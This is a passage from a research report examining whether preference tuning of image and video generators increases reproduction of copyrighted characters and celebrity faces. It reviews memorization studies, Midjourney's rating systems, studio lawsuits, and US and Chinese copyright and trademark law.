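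These differences could also hide a real effect of tuning. If a developer removed many pictures of famous characters from the training data and then tuned the model on preferences, the model's rate could be average even if tuning had raised it. The other models in the table may also have had preference tuning. The direction of the effect also depends on the reward. Shi and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can reduce copying when the reward penalizes it.

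Comparing the same model before and after preference tuning would avoid these problems, and the developers of Stable Diffusion 3 had suitable pairs of models. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) describes how they applied DPO to base models with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. They trained a small set of added weights, left the original network unchanged, and asked people to compare images for 128 prompts. DPO generally made the images more attractive and improved the spelling of text in them. The developers were testing image quality and did not run prompts describing unnamed characters through both versions, which would have directly measured how tuning affects the reproduction of characters.

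The experiment also doesn't show that Stability AI used DPO on the version it released as Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. That model had the highest rate of the three open models in the Sony test, at 44%, but this isn't evidence about preference tuning.

### Characters in video

VideoFusion is an old and fairly simple video generator, but it produced 28 of the 50 characters when given their names, about as many as the image models did. He et al. checked the first, middle and last frames of each 16-frame clip. Prompt rewriting and negative prompts worked less well than they did for images, and about 11 characters still appeared.

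There appear to be no comparable counts for current video generators. *Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos*, from October 2026, calls video relatively underexplored. The paper focuses particularly on tools that animate a picture the user supplies. If someone uploads a picture of Mario and receives a video of him, the tool may not have memorized him, so a test of what a video model learned in training would have to use only text prompts.

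### Faces that models know by name

For real people, the name matters more than a description, because few people have anything as distinctive as Mario's cap. In *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested which names cause a model to draw the right face. They selected 1,269 people from English Wikipedia, ranging from very famous to obscure, and made four images of each with SDXL, FLUX.1-dev and a faster version of each model. They then used a face-recognition network to compare the images with a real photograph of the person.

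The models generally produced more recognizable likenesses of more famous people, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.53 between page views and resemblance. When a model hadn't learned a name, it tended to generate a face that fit the gender or ethnicity the name suggested. Page views measure public interest rather than the number of training pictures, so the correlation doesn't separate the effect of fame from that of repetition in the training data.

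The researchers also tried to detect memorized faces without photographs of the people. They compared each real name with a slightly altered version, such as "Jolie Fuster" for "Jodie Foster". SDXL's images of Foster resembled one another, while a made-up name tended to produce several different women. The researchers combined this consistency with a measure of how much a name's average face differed from those of other names. Together, the two measures distinguished real names from altered ones 79% of the time for SDXL and 72% to 75% for the other models, compared with 50% by chance. For the more famous half of the names, the figure for SDXL was 90%.

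Consistency alone explained 55% of the variation in resemblance for SDXL but only 14% to 22% for the two FLUX models. Alper and colleagues suggest that models optimized for aesthetic quality, such as FLUX, produce less varied images anyway. A FLUX model might therefore draw nearly the same face four times without having memorized anyone.

The FLUX models also reproduced fewer famous faces. For the celebrity Casey Wilson, similarity to the real photograph was above 0.37 with both SDXL models and below 0.07 with both FLUX models. One might expect the opposite if optimizing for human taste strongly favored famous faces, but the training captions may explain the difference. Some users suspect that FLUX's developers removed personal names from the captions or replaced the captions with new descriptions. Either step could greatly reduce the number of faces the model links to names, which would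 make any effect of tuning hard to detect.

The face-recognition scores only roughly measure what people would recognize. When online workers judged the resemblance for 100 celebrities, their ratings correlated with the scores at 0.56. The correlation was 0.74 for White celebrities but 0.44 for Black and 0.36 for Asian celebrities, so the method is a poor basis for comparing how often models reproduce people from different groups.

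### Where the faces and characters come from

Web training data names many celebrities. Hong and colleagues audited CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned web images that overlaps substantially with LAION. They searched a random sample of 12.8 million for the names of about 48,000 well-known living people, checking both the captions and any text inside the images. Roughly 113,000 items, just under 1%, named at least one. Donald Trump's name appeared more than twice as often as anyone else's, and most of the 113,000 items named people from the United States or the United Kingdom.

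If the sample is representative, the full collection has about 113 million such items, or an average of roughly 2,500 for each of the 45,829 names found. Verma and colleagues found that recognizable imitation begins at 200 to 600 images, well below that average. The average overstates the number for a typical celebrity, because a few people account for many of the mentions and not every caption that names someone accompanies a picture of them. Still, thousands of people may appear often enough for a model to learn their faces.

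CommonPool's download tool blurs faces by default, but users can turn this off, and Hong and colleagues estimate that the tool misses at least 100 million images of real faces. They excluded fictional characters from their count, so the audit doesn't show how often characters such as Mario appear.

Choosing training pictures by license doesn't necessarily keep characters out either. The developers of CommonCanvas-XL-C, an open image generator, trained it only on photographs with Creative Commons licenses, which let others reuse a photographer's work. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) still shows recognizable images of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader and Iron Man that the model generated. The paper also shows training images of the first three, presumably photographs of costumes, toys or displays.

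The published prompts named the characters, and the guidance settings were 10 to 20, stronger than the 7.5 used in the Sony test. The images therefore show that the model can draw these characters, but not how often it would do so unprompted. Even if a developer uses only openly licensed photographs, the model may still be able to draw protected characters, and preference tuning could amplify them.

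## What deployed products and lawsuits reveal

Midjourney, which sells subscriptions to an image and video generator, asks its users to rate pictures. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery are suing it over the characters its models generate. The public record shows that ratings shape Midjourney's images and that generic prompts can produce famous characters, but it doesn't show whether the ratings make those characters more likely to appear. Outsiders can't compare a Midjourney model before and after it was trained on ratings, and a product's images also depend on its training data, its filters and its users' requests.

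### How ratings shape Midjourney's images

Midjourney's most direct use of ratings is a feature called personalization. A user rates images on the company's website, then adds "--p" to a prompt to get results that suit their taste. In *Profiles and Moodboards*, its announcement of a later version, Midjourney required at least 40 ratings and expected a user's profile to be fairly stable by 200. Users could also upload pictures to personalize the model.

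According to Midjourney's *Personalization for Niji*, an announcement about its anime model, personalization changes "all elements of the images", not only their style. If that includes the subject, a user who rated pictures of Mario highly might get him more often from the prompt "a video game plumber". The announcement gives no example of a change in who appears.

Users' collective taste also seems to affect the default model, which fills in details that a prompt leaves undefined, such as the plumber's identity. The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images* reports the company's explanation that, before personalization, its algorithms filled in these details with their own "preferences", which generally reflected the combined preferences and biases of its community.

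The explanation doesn't specify how the community's taste influences the model. Midjourney might use ratings as a reward, fine-tune on top-rated images, or choose training pictures that resemble popular ones. Training on popular pictures could easily teach the model new characters, which would be hard to do with a reward.

The developers of the anime model Nijijourney found that taste varied greatly. Their *Introducing Personalization* describes an early experiment in which participants ranked pairs of images, and the developers turned each person's choices into a personalized style. They then shuffled images in all the styles and asked participants to pick their favorites. Some styles looked dubious to the developer running the test, but the people whose rankings had produced them picked them every time. If individual tastes differ this much, a model tuned on everyone's ratings would mainly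 learn preferences that many people share. These could include a liking for famous characters, but the experiment compared styles and didn't test for that.

A small group of raters could also have a large influence. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who rated images for Midjourney, easily ranked among the top daily raters and inferred that the company had too few raters and gave them too little incentive. Gwern also gained little from rating more than about 400 images, and suspected that the rating page might prioritize Midjourney's own ranking tasks over personalization. This is only one user's impression, but if a few enthusiasts supply many of the votes, their fondness for superheroes could affect the images other users get.

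Much about the training remains secret despite another lawsuit, in which artists asked Midjourney to describe its process, including post-training and fine-tuning. A joint letter to the court in *Andersen et al. v. Stability AI Ltd., et al* (2025) quotes the company's answer that it filtered two LAION collections to prepare "a dataset of desirable images". The letter also cites internal documents that mention separate filters for pretraining and fine-tuning version 5.

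The artists wanted to know what made an image "desirable", arguing that the criteria would show that Midjourney deliberately targeted high-quality copyrighted work. Midjourney replied that it had described every training stage and that the artists' question didn't cover filters. Redactions hide much of the detail in the public letter, so outsiders can't tell whether user ratings helped define "desirable".

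Personalization would allow a cleaner test than comparing rival products. A researcher could build one profile by favoring known characters and another by rejecting them, then run the same prompts, none of which names a character, with each profile and with no profile. The test would show whether ratings can change who appears, but not how much they have already changed the default output.

### The characters in the complaints

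Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery followed in September. Both suits allege that the company infringed copyright by training on the studios' works and by distributing images and videos of their characters. Judge John Kronstadt of the federal court in Los Angeles combined the cases that November, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Kronstadt consolidates Disney and Warner Brothers’ suit v. Midjourney* (2025).

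Many of the examples in the complaints against Midjourney came from prompts that named the character. Warner Bros. Discovery's *Complaint* (2025) shows images that Midjourney generated from simple requests for Superman, Batman, Wonder Woman, Tweety and Scooby-Doo. IPWatchdog's *Disney and Universal Become Latest to Sue Midjourney Over Generative AI Service* (2025) reports that the earlier complaint by those two studios includes dozens of examples. Images generated from prompts that name a character show that the model had learned the character and could follow instructions.

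The complaints also include prompts that do not name the character. The table below lists examples from Warner Bros. Discovery, IPWatchdog, Georgetown Law's Tech Institute, and *The Media Empire Strikes Back* by the law firm Sterne Kessler.

| Prompt | What Midjourney drew | What the prompt asks for |
|---|---|---|
| "Princess Elsa singing in front of an ice castle, Frozen animated movie" | Elsa | The character and film by name |
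| "Darth Vader walking around the Death Star with a red lightsaber" | Darth Vader | The character by name |
| "black armor with light sword" | Darth Vader | Two of his distinctive features |
| "popular movie screencap" | Known film characters | A frame from an existing film |
| "classic comic book superhero battle" | Superman, Batman and the Flash | Superheroes, probably established ones |
| "Superhero fight scene" | A protected character | Any superheroes |
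| "animated toys" | Scenes from *Toy Story* | Any animated toys |

Some of the prompts that don't name a character still suggest an existing one. Someone who asks for a "popular movie screencap" has requested a picture from a real film, so an invented character would arguably be a worse answer. The word "classic" also suggests heroes who already exist. "Superhero fight scene" and "animated toys" are closer to a fair test, because new characters would fit them just as well.

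Even those results don't necessarily reflect raters' preferences. Web captions may associate "animated toys" with *Toy Story*, much as they associate "videogame" and "plumber" with Mario, so a model could draw the film's characters before anyone rated its outputs.

The studios also object to how Midjourney displays their characters. Sterne Kessler reports that Midjourney automatically places many such images on its public Explore page, which the studios see as a way to attract customers. Warner Bros. Discovery adds that Midjourney TV, a 24-hour streaming channel, promotes videos made with the service. Public galleries could create a feedback loop in which users see popular characters, request more of them and rate the results highly.

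That loop is conjecture. In the *Joint Rule 26(f) Report* (2025) from Disney, Universal and Midjourney, neither side mentions user ratings in its statement of the case. The studios allege that Midjourney copied their works to "train and fine tune" its model, but that allegation is about the pictures the model learned from, not people's votes on its outputs.

### Why the examples don't give a rate

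Lawyers selected the images in the complaints, and nobody outside the studios' teams knows how many attempts they discarded. Midjourney asked for all the prompts and outputs, but in June 2026 the court ruled that the unused ones were protected work product, meaning material prepared for litigation (Tushnet, 2026, *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*).

The missing attempts matter because even a rare result can supply an example. If the prompt "animated toys" produced Woody from *Toy Story* in only 1% of images, someone who generated 100 images would have a 63% chance of getting him at least once, and that image would look as striking as one from a prompt that always produced him.

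The studios agreed to disclose the images that Midjourney generated alongside each published one. If all the images from one request show Woody, the prompt probably produces him regularly. But lawyers may have found that prompt after trying many others that failed.

Users' prompts could provide a better estimate. According to the court, the case involves tens of millions of subscriber prompts associated with the studios' works, and the parties were finalizing a method for sampling them. Midjourney said in the joint report that it had more than a billion user images, the vast majority unrelated to those works. Dividing one figure by the other wouldn't give a reliable rate, since one prompt can produce several images and the figures come from different dates. Many of the prompts may also have named a character, which would make them evidence of user demand.

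A sample that separated prompts that name a character from those that don't would show how often users get characters they didn't request. To isolate the effect of ratings, Midjourney would also have to run the prompts that don't name a character through saved copies of a model from before and after it was trained on the ratings.

Tushnet, a law professor, criticizes the ruling for making it harder to investigate how much effort an infringing output required. The court pointed out, however, that Midjourney can search its own records for the studios' prompts. The company may therefore be able to work out how many attempts failed.

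### Midjourney's defense and the blocked videos

Midjourney's main defense is fair use, a doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. In the joint report, it argues that it had to train its models on billions of public images so they could learn how words relate to things, and that this use is highly transformative because it lets people create new pictures. It also argues that many images of the studios' characters are commentary, noncommercial fan art or work by the studios' own employees and partners.

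Midjourney adds that its users, not the company, prompt the tool to create images. This is an argument about legal responsibility, but it also suggests that characters appear because people ask for them. That explains why Superman appears when a user names him better than it explains why *Toy Story* scenes appear in response to "animated toys".

Midjourney also wants to know how the studios develop and use AI. It argues that similar training by the studios would be strong evidence that their industry considers the practice fair (Grant, 2026, *Midjourney strikes back*). The June ruling had restricted this request, and Midjourney asked for a review. Judge Kronstadt questioned the restrictions at a hearing described in Daily Journal's *Midjourney presses studios for broader AI discovery in copyright case*.

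The studios' best evidence that Midjourney could block their characters comes from the company's video tool. Warner Bros. Discovery alleges that the tool initially blocked attempts to animate many images of the studio's characters. Midjourney removed that protection in August 2025 and told subscribers to expect "fewer blocked jobs". Disney and Universal say the protection lasted about two months and never applied to still images. If these accounts are right, Midjourney could identify at least some protected characters and chose to stop blocking them.

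Such a block could also change the preference data, because users can't rate videos the service doesn't generate. A company that tunes on ratings would collect fewer votes in favor of protected characters while the block was in place. It isn't clear whether Midjourney uses ratings to tune its video model.

### What the training data could reveal

The studios are due to receive much better evidence about what the models learned. On September 29, 2026, the court approved an agreement covering the data used to train versions 4 to 8 of Midjourney's image model and its video model. According to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026), Midjourney must copy all of this data, including captions and metadata, to cloud storage controlled by the studios' lawyers and experts. A named person must also declare under penalty of perjury that the company left nothing out.

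With this data, the studios' experts could count how often each character appears. If the data is labeled by training stage, they could also check whether characters appear in a larger share of the fine-tuning images than of the pretraining images. A larger share would suggest that selecting "desirable" pictures favored characters, even if no rater intended it.

The data may still not show the effect of preference tuning. PayAuthors' summary of the order does not list user ratings or reward models, although the metadata might include scores for individual images. The public may never see the results unless the parties describe them in open filings.

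The case has continued past the August 19, 2026 deadline for private mediation reported in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Kronstadt order for Disney v. Midjourney to private mediation* (2025). In July, Midjourney asked the court to dismiss the claim that it contributed to its users' infringement. The studios oppose the request, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*, and it was still pending in mid-October.

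### Sora 2 and the demand for known characters

OpenAI launched Sora 2, a video model with its own social app, on September 30, 2025. Users quickly filled the app with clips of characters such as Pikachu and SpongeBob SquarePants. OpenAI at first expected rights holders to opt out if they didn't want their characters to appear. Within days, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised rights holders more control, closer to the opt-in rule that already applied to living people's likenesses.

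The use of real people's likenesses also caused disputes. In October, OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. at his estate's request. It also strengthened its safeguards after the actor Bryan Cranston objected to videos that used his likeness without consent.

The episode shows that many people wanted videos of known characters and people, but it doesn't show that they would prefer such videos when they hadn't asked for them. People posting to a social feed have a special reason to choose familiar characters, because a joke about SpongeBob works only if viewers recognize him.

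Midjourney's users make similar requests. *Scooby-Doo and the Case of Stolen IP* describes images shared on the messaging platform Discord that combine fictional worlds, including one of Batman with R2-D2 from *Star Wars*. The user almost certainly asked for that pairing.

This demand could still influence outputs for prompts that don't name a character if a reward model learned to favor the characters users often request and rate highly. There is no public evidence that this happened with Sora 2.

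Demand also gives companies a reason to license characters. Briefly's *The Disney-OpenAI Deal Redefines the AI Copyright War* describes an agreement under which Disney would let OpenAI use its characters in a video model and take a $1 billion stake in the company. More recognizable characters in generated videos therefore wouldn't necessarily mean more infringement, because the same video of a Disney character could be licensed on one service and unlicensed on another.

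### What public leaderboards might reward

Public leaderboards could encourage developers to let their models draw well-known characters, even if the developers never tune on users' ratings. No available data shows how votes on sites such as Arena change when one image contains a protected character or one model refuses to draw it.

Refusals could affect a model's leaderboard score more than voters' slight preference for known characters. On the scale that leaderboards commonly use, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. Suppose 5% of prompts name a protected character or a celebrity, and one model refuses 80% of those, about the rate for the strictest services in Sony's test. If it loses every vote after a refusal and wins half of the others, it wins 48% overall and finishes about 14 points behind an otherwise equal rival. The penalty disappears if the site discards comparisons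 that include refusals.

Now suppose neither model refuses anything, but one draws a known character for another 5% of prompts, none of which names a character. If voters prefer its image in 65% of those comparisons and the models are otherwise equal, it wins 50.75% of all comparisons, which puts its score about 5 points ahead. By comparison, the tuning method that Arena researchers tested raised FLUX.2's score by 69 points.

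The percentages in both examples are invented, but Arena's researchers could calculate real ones from its votes. They could select votes where the prompt didn't name a character and only one of the two images showed a known one, check that the images were similar in quality and fit to the prompt, and count how often voters chose the image with the character.

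## When a generated character infringes copyright or trademark

If preference tuning makes a generator draw Mario more often, not every extra picture is unlawful. Copyright restricts copying his design, even in a picture that only one person sees. Trademark law restricts using him in ways that mislead buyers about who made or approved a product, so it usually matters only once someone uses the picture in business. The studios' suits against Midjourney rest on American copyright law. Chinese courts have reached final judgments on generated characters, but no American court appears to have done so.

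### When a character has its own copyright

The copyright in a film or game can cover a character apart from any one picture, so someone can infringe it by drawing the character in a pose that no artist ever drew. The leading test comes from *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), a case about a man who sold full-size replicas of Batman's car. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the Batmobile was itself a protected character because it met three conditions:

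1. It has physical as well as conceptual qualities.
2. It is delineated well enough that people recognize it as the same character whenever it appears. Its appearance can change if it keeps consistent, identifiable traits.
3. It is especially distinctive and contains some unique elements of expression, which excludes stock figures.

Mario should easily meet all three conditions. He has a physical appearance as well as a name and a trade, he has had the same cap, mustache and overalls for decades, and the combination is unique to him. A generic man with a wrench would fail the second and third conditions.

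Most of the traits that let a rater recognize Mario also qualify him for copyright protection. If raters favor recognizable characters, their votes will tend to favor copyrighted ones, even though raters aren't asked to consider copyright.

A court has applied *Towle* in a lawsuit over an AI generator. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the image and video generator Hailuo AI, and a Singapore affiliate. The defendants argued that the studios had not shown that they owned copyrights in the characters separately from the films. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), the court said that the studios had identified dozens of well-known characters that met the *Towle* standard. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Blumenfeld Jr. rejects motions to dismiss* (2026) shows that the opinion reproduced one of the studios'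 examples, an image of the *Star Wars* robots R2-D2 and C-3PO. The court was ruling on motions to dismiss, a stage before trial at which a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true.

The owner must also show that the output is substantially similar to the protected character. Courts in the Ninth Circuit first compare specific features, leaving out ideas and stock elements, and then ask whether an ordinary audience would find the two similar overall. A mustached man in overalls shares only an idea with Mario. A picture that also includes the red cap with an M on it, the round nose and the yellow buttons probably copies protected expression. A jury could decide either way about a stout plumber with the mustache and a plain green cap.

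The detectors in extraction studies don't apply this test. Hoag and colleagues' detector flagged any character it recognized, but a picture can be recognizable as Mario without copying enough of him to infringe. Some recognizable pictures are also parodies that fair use protects. In their experiment, 28% of longer video game descriptions produced a recognizable subject, but for these reasons that figure is not an infringement rate.

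### Copying without meaning to

To prove direct infringement, a plaintiff must show that it owns the copyright and that the defendant copied protected expression. It doesn't have to show that the defendant intended to infringe or even knew the original existed. A user who types "a video game plumber", gets Mario and puts him on a website can infringe without ever having heard of Nintendo. An innocent infringer is still liable, though a court may reduce the damages.

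Independent creation is a defense to copyright infringement, so an artist who came up with the same red-capped plumber without having seen Mario would not infringe. The defense is unlikely to cover a generator trained on thousands of pictures of Mario, because the training shows access to the original, which courts treat as evidence of copying.

The wording of the prompt matters more in deciding who is responsible. American courts generally require a direct infringer to have engaged in "volitional conduct", meaning they did something that caused the particular copy, beyond running a system that other people operate. The owner of a copy shop usually isn't a direct infringer when a customer uses the machine to copy a novel, because the customer chose the novel and brought it in.

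Unlike a copy shop customer, a Midjourney user doesn't bring a picture of Mario. A user who names Mario in the prompt has still chosen the character, so the company can compare itself to the copy shop. But if the prompt is only "a video game plumber" and the output is Mario, the model supplied the character. The studios make a similar argument against MiniMax, alleging that Hailuo's outputs often contain costumes, accessories and backgrounds "beyond what was specified in the prompt".

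Preference tuning could strengthen the case against the company. In the example from the first section, tuning raised Mario's share of the pictures for that prompt from 20% to 40%, so half of the Marios would not have appeared without the company's tuning. But a company that never tuned its model still chose the training pictures, and a court might hold it responsible for that choice alone. A company could also answer that it rewarded whatever users liked and that none of its staff selected Mario. No American court appears to have ruled on tuning in this context.

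### The Ultraman and Medusa rulings

In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court in China held a website's operator liable for reproducing and adapting Ultraman, a Japanese television superhero. The website, given the alias Tab in the published judgment, produced images of the character when users asked for him. The operator was liable even though it had not trained the model and had obtained the images through another company's service.

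Wolters Kluwer's *“Awaken, the warrior of light” What lessons can we learn from Ultraman?* describes the duties the operator neglected under China's 2023 rules for generative AI. The operator gave rights holders no convenient way to complain, did not warn users against infringing, and did not label the images as AI-generated. After the suit began, it blocked prompts containing "Ultraman", but prompts containing "Tiga", a character in the series, still produced similar images. The court ordered the operator to stop the infringement and pay 10,000 yuan, about €1,270, instead of the 300,000 the plaintiff wanted. The court cited the operator's efforts to block the images and the fact that only paying members could generate them. It refused to order the deletion of Ultraman pictures from the training data because the operator had not supplied the pictures.

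Under the same Chinese rules, providers must correct unlawful output through measures such as further training. Tuning with a reward that penalizes protected characters, like the one Shi and colleagues tested, might count as such a measure. A provider whose tuning instead encouraged protected characters would have difficulty justifying it under these rules.

In *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, Ma, Xu and Wu (2026) describe two later cases involving LoRA models, small sets of added weights that teach an existing generator a new subject. In one, users of a platform in Hangzhou uploaded Ultraman pictures, trained LoRA models on them and shared the results. The court held the platform liable for contributing to the infringement because the platform should have known of the infringement and did not take the necessary steps. It awarded 30,000 yuan, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in December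 2024.

In the other case, a user trained and published a LoRA model of Medusa, a character in a Chinese animated series. A Shanghai court held the user directly liable in November 2025 but cleared the platform, which had taken reasonable care. An appeal court upheld the ruling, according to MLex's *Chinese court upholds copyright-infringement finding in AI model-training case* (2026).

Ma and colleagues find a consensus in these cases that a platform doesn't infringe directly when users supply both the pictures and the prompts, and that it doesn't have to screen uploads. That reasoning does little to protect a developer that trains a model on pictures of Mario and then tunes it on its users' votes, because those users supply only a prompt, which may not mention Mario.

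Google may be held responsible for infringing text that its Gemini model generates if the EU's top court follows the opinion of one of its advisers, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The case concerns news articles, and the opinion does not bind the court.

### The *Cox* ruling and Midjourney's motion

A company that doesn't infringe directly may still be liable for its users' infringement. American law has two forms of this secondary liability. Contributory liability depends on what the company intended. Vicarious liability applies if the company profits directly from the infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer.

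The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* made contributory liability much harder to establish. Cox sells internet access to about 6 million subscribers. Over roughly two years, record companies sent it 163,148 notices of infringement on its subscribers' connections, and it cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. The Supreme Court reversed on March 25, 2026.

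Justice Thomas, writing for seven of the nine justices, held that a provider is liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, and that a copyright owner can prove this intent in just two ways:

- **Inducement.** The provider actively encouraged infringement through specific acts. The Court's example was *Grokster* (2005), in which companies promoted their file-sharing software as a tool for infringement.
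- **A tailored service.** The service has no substantial or commercially significant use other than infringement. The Betamax video recorder failed this test in 1984 because people could lawfully use it to record a program and watch it later.

A company is not secondarily liable for copyright infringement merely because it knows that some customers will infringe or fails to stop them. Law professor Tyler Ochoa (2026) observes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seemingly rejected a standard that appeals courts had used for more than 50 years, under which a company was liable if it knew of infringement and materially contributed to it. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, object that the opinion "mangles the ordinary meaning" of intent, but warn critics not to overlook the larger picture.

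Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have left open other grounds for contributory liability. Under the common law of aiding and abetting, she wrote, a court can sometimes infer intent when someone knows that a result is substantially certain and goes ahead anyway. A company that found in its own tests that the prompt "animated toys" nearly always produced *Toy Story* characters might come close to that standard. Under the majority's rule, that knowledge alone would not make the company contributorily liable.

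On July 21, 2026, Midjourney asked for judgment on the contributory infringement claim. It argued that a service isn't liable merely because some users use it to infringe, and that the studios had not alleged the affirmative encouragement that inducement requires (MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026)). It also said there was no evidence that it had displayed copyrighted material or encouraged users to produce it, according to Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026).

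The studios answered in August that *Cox* protects passive internet providers but leaves room for claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement. They said that their complaints contain many allegations of such intent and that Midjourney's motion does not address vicarious liability (MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026)). Midjourney replied that the studios relied on unreasonable inferences and third parties' conduct, none of which amounted to "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement (MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026)). PayAuthors still listed the motion as pending in October, and no ruling has turned up since. Even if Midjourney wins the motion, the direct infringement claim will continue.

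Other courts have begun to decide which contributory claims can proceed after *Cox*. The table shows how these claims have fared, based on the Loeb & Loeb summary of the MiniMax case, Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026), Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style, LLC v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) and Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026).

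| Defendant | What the plaintiffs alleged | Contributory claim |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | It advertised Hailuo with pictures of the studios' characters | Goes forward |
| NVIDIA | It gave customers scripts for downloading a dataset that contained pirated books | Goes forward |
| X (formerly Twitter) | It ignored more than 100 notices about a photographer's pictures | Goes forward |
| Meta | It kept unlicensed songs in music libraries on its social media platforms | Dismissed, with all other secondary claims |
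| OpenAI | Its users obtained infringing copies of news articles | Dropped by *The New York Times* |

The claims that survived did so at an early stage, before anyone had to prove them. MiniMax's case is the closest to Midjourney's, because both involve generators that draw the studios' characters. But MiniMax called Hailuo a "Hollywood studio in your pocket", put the characters in its own advertisements and paid Instagram users to promote it with them. If the studios' account of Midjourney is right, its public gallery, its streaming channel and its promise of "fewer blocked jobs" also put infringing pictures before customers or made them easier to get, though less directly than an advertisement built around Superman. Removing a filter would presumably not be enough by itself, since the court in *Cox* repeated that failing to prevent infringement isn't inducement, but announcing the removal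 to subscribers is closer to an act of encouragement.

### What tuning could show about intent and fair use

Tuning on votes is a poor fit for inducement, because it changes the model without communicating anything to users. The fit is especially poor when the prompt doesn't name a character, since a user who asked for a plumber and got Mario was not encouraged to infringe. The more often a model adds Mario unprompted, the stronger the case that the company copied him directly rather than inducing users to infringe.

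Internal documents could change this. If a company told its raters to reward famous characters because they attract subscribers, then advertised how well its model draws them, the instructions would help explain the purpose of the advertisement. None of the published rating guidelines described earlier contains such an instruction.

The argument that tuning "tailors" a service to infringement is weaker still. The test is whether the service has substantial lawful uses, and a generator that draws Mario for 40% of plumber prompts also draws birthday cards and kitchens. The NVIDIA ruling offers plaintiffs a narrower argument, because the judge considered the download scripts separately from the larger software package. By that reasoning, a LoRA model that draws only Ultraman might count as tailored, but an ordinary tuned generator would not.

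Tuning might matter more for vicarious liability, because it is further evidence that a company can control what its model produces, whereas Cox could not control what its subscribers downloaded. High ratings for famous characters might also help show that the characters attract paying customers. However, the appeals court had rejected vicarious liability in Cox's case because it found no direct financial benefit from the infringement. A company that charges every subscriber the same fee could make a similar argument.

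Willfulness affects how much an infringer pays. American law lets a copyright owner choose statutory damages, which don't require proof of loss, of up to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. Infringement is willful if the infringer knew it was infringing or recklessly ignored that it was. A company that tuned its model on votes and never checked which characters appeared would be hard to call willful on that basis alone. A company that found that tuning made prompts without names produce more protected characters, and released the model anyway, would have more difficulty denying willfulness.

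Statutory damages depend on the number of works infringed, regardless of how many copies the infringer made. Cox faced up to $1.5 billion because the case covered 10,017 works. If a model draws Mario twice as often after tuning, the maximum award for Mario doesn't double, but if it draws twice as many different characters, the maximum total might nearly double. The number of different characters a model draws therefore matters as much in court as how often it draws any one of them. The theory in the second section suggests that tuning mostly changes how often a model draws each character.

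Tuning could also weaken a fair use defense. Courts consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, how much the user took and the effect on the original's market. Midjourney argues that it copied images in training to learn how words relate to things, which is a different purpose from entertaining people with cartoons. That argument is harder to maintain if a later stage of training rewards pictures that entertain people because they show a known cartoon character. The Supreme Court held in *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023) that a commercial use with much the same purpose as the original needs some further justification. Licensing agreements such as the one between Disney and OpenAI also suggest a market exists for generated characters, which unlicensed ones could harm.

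A company could respond that tuning on its own model's outputs doesn't copy any more pictures of Mario, so it doesn't change the fair use question about the original training. Courts have not settled how much the outputs matter to that question. In September 2026 another appeals court, the Third Circuit, rejected a fair use defense from ROSS, a legal research startup that had used a competitor's material to train its tool. The court stressed that the case didn't involve generative AI, but lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in generative AI cases, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

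### When the character is also a trademark

A trademark identifies where a product comes from. Mario's picture on a box identifies the product as Nintendo's, so he can be a trademark as well as a copyrighted character. A trademark can last as long as its owner keeps using it, even after the copyright expires.

Trademark infringement in the United States requires a likelihood of confusion and use in commerce, meaning use in connection with selling or promoting goods or services. To judge whether confusion is likely, courts consider factors such as how strong the mark is, how similar the two marks and the two products are, and whether anyone was actually confused. It is enough that buyers are likely to think Nintendo sponsored or approved a product, even if they don't think Nintendo made it.

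Dilution law protects only famous marks and doesn't require confusion. It covers uses that make a mark less distinctive (blurring) or harm its reputation (tarnishment), but exempts noncommercial use, news reporting and some parodies. In 2025, a judge rejected an early challenge to a dilution claim that news publishers had brought against OpenAI and Microsoft over a language model's outputs (Loeb & Loeb's *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp* (2025)). The publishers later dropped the claim (Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026)), so the court won't decide in this case how dilution law applies to generated material.

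Expressive works have had extra protection since *Rogers v. Grimaldi* (1989), in which the dancer Ginger Rogers sued over Federico Fellini's film *Ginger and Fred*. The appeals court held that using a name or mark in an artistic work is lawful unless it has no artistic relevance to the work or explicitly misleads people about its source. Someone who uses a generator to make a short film about Mario's retirement could try this defense against a trademark claim, but not against a copyright claim.

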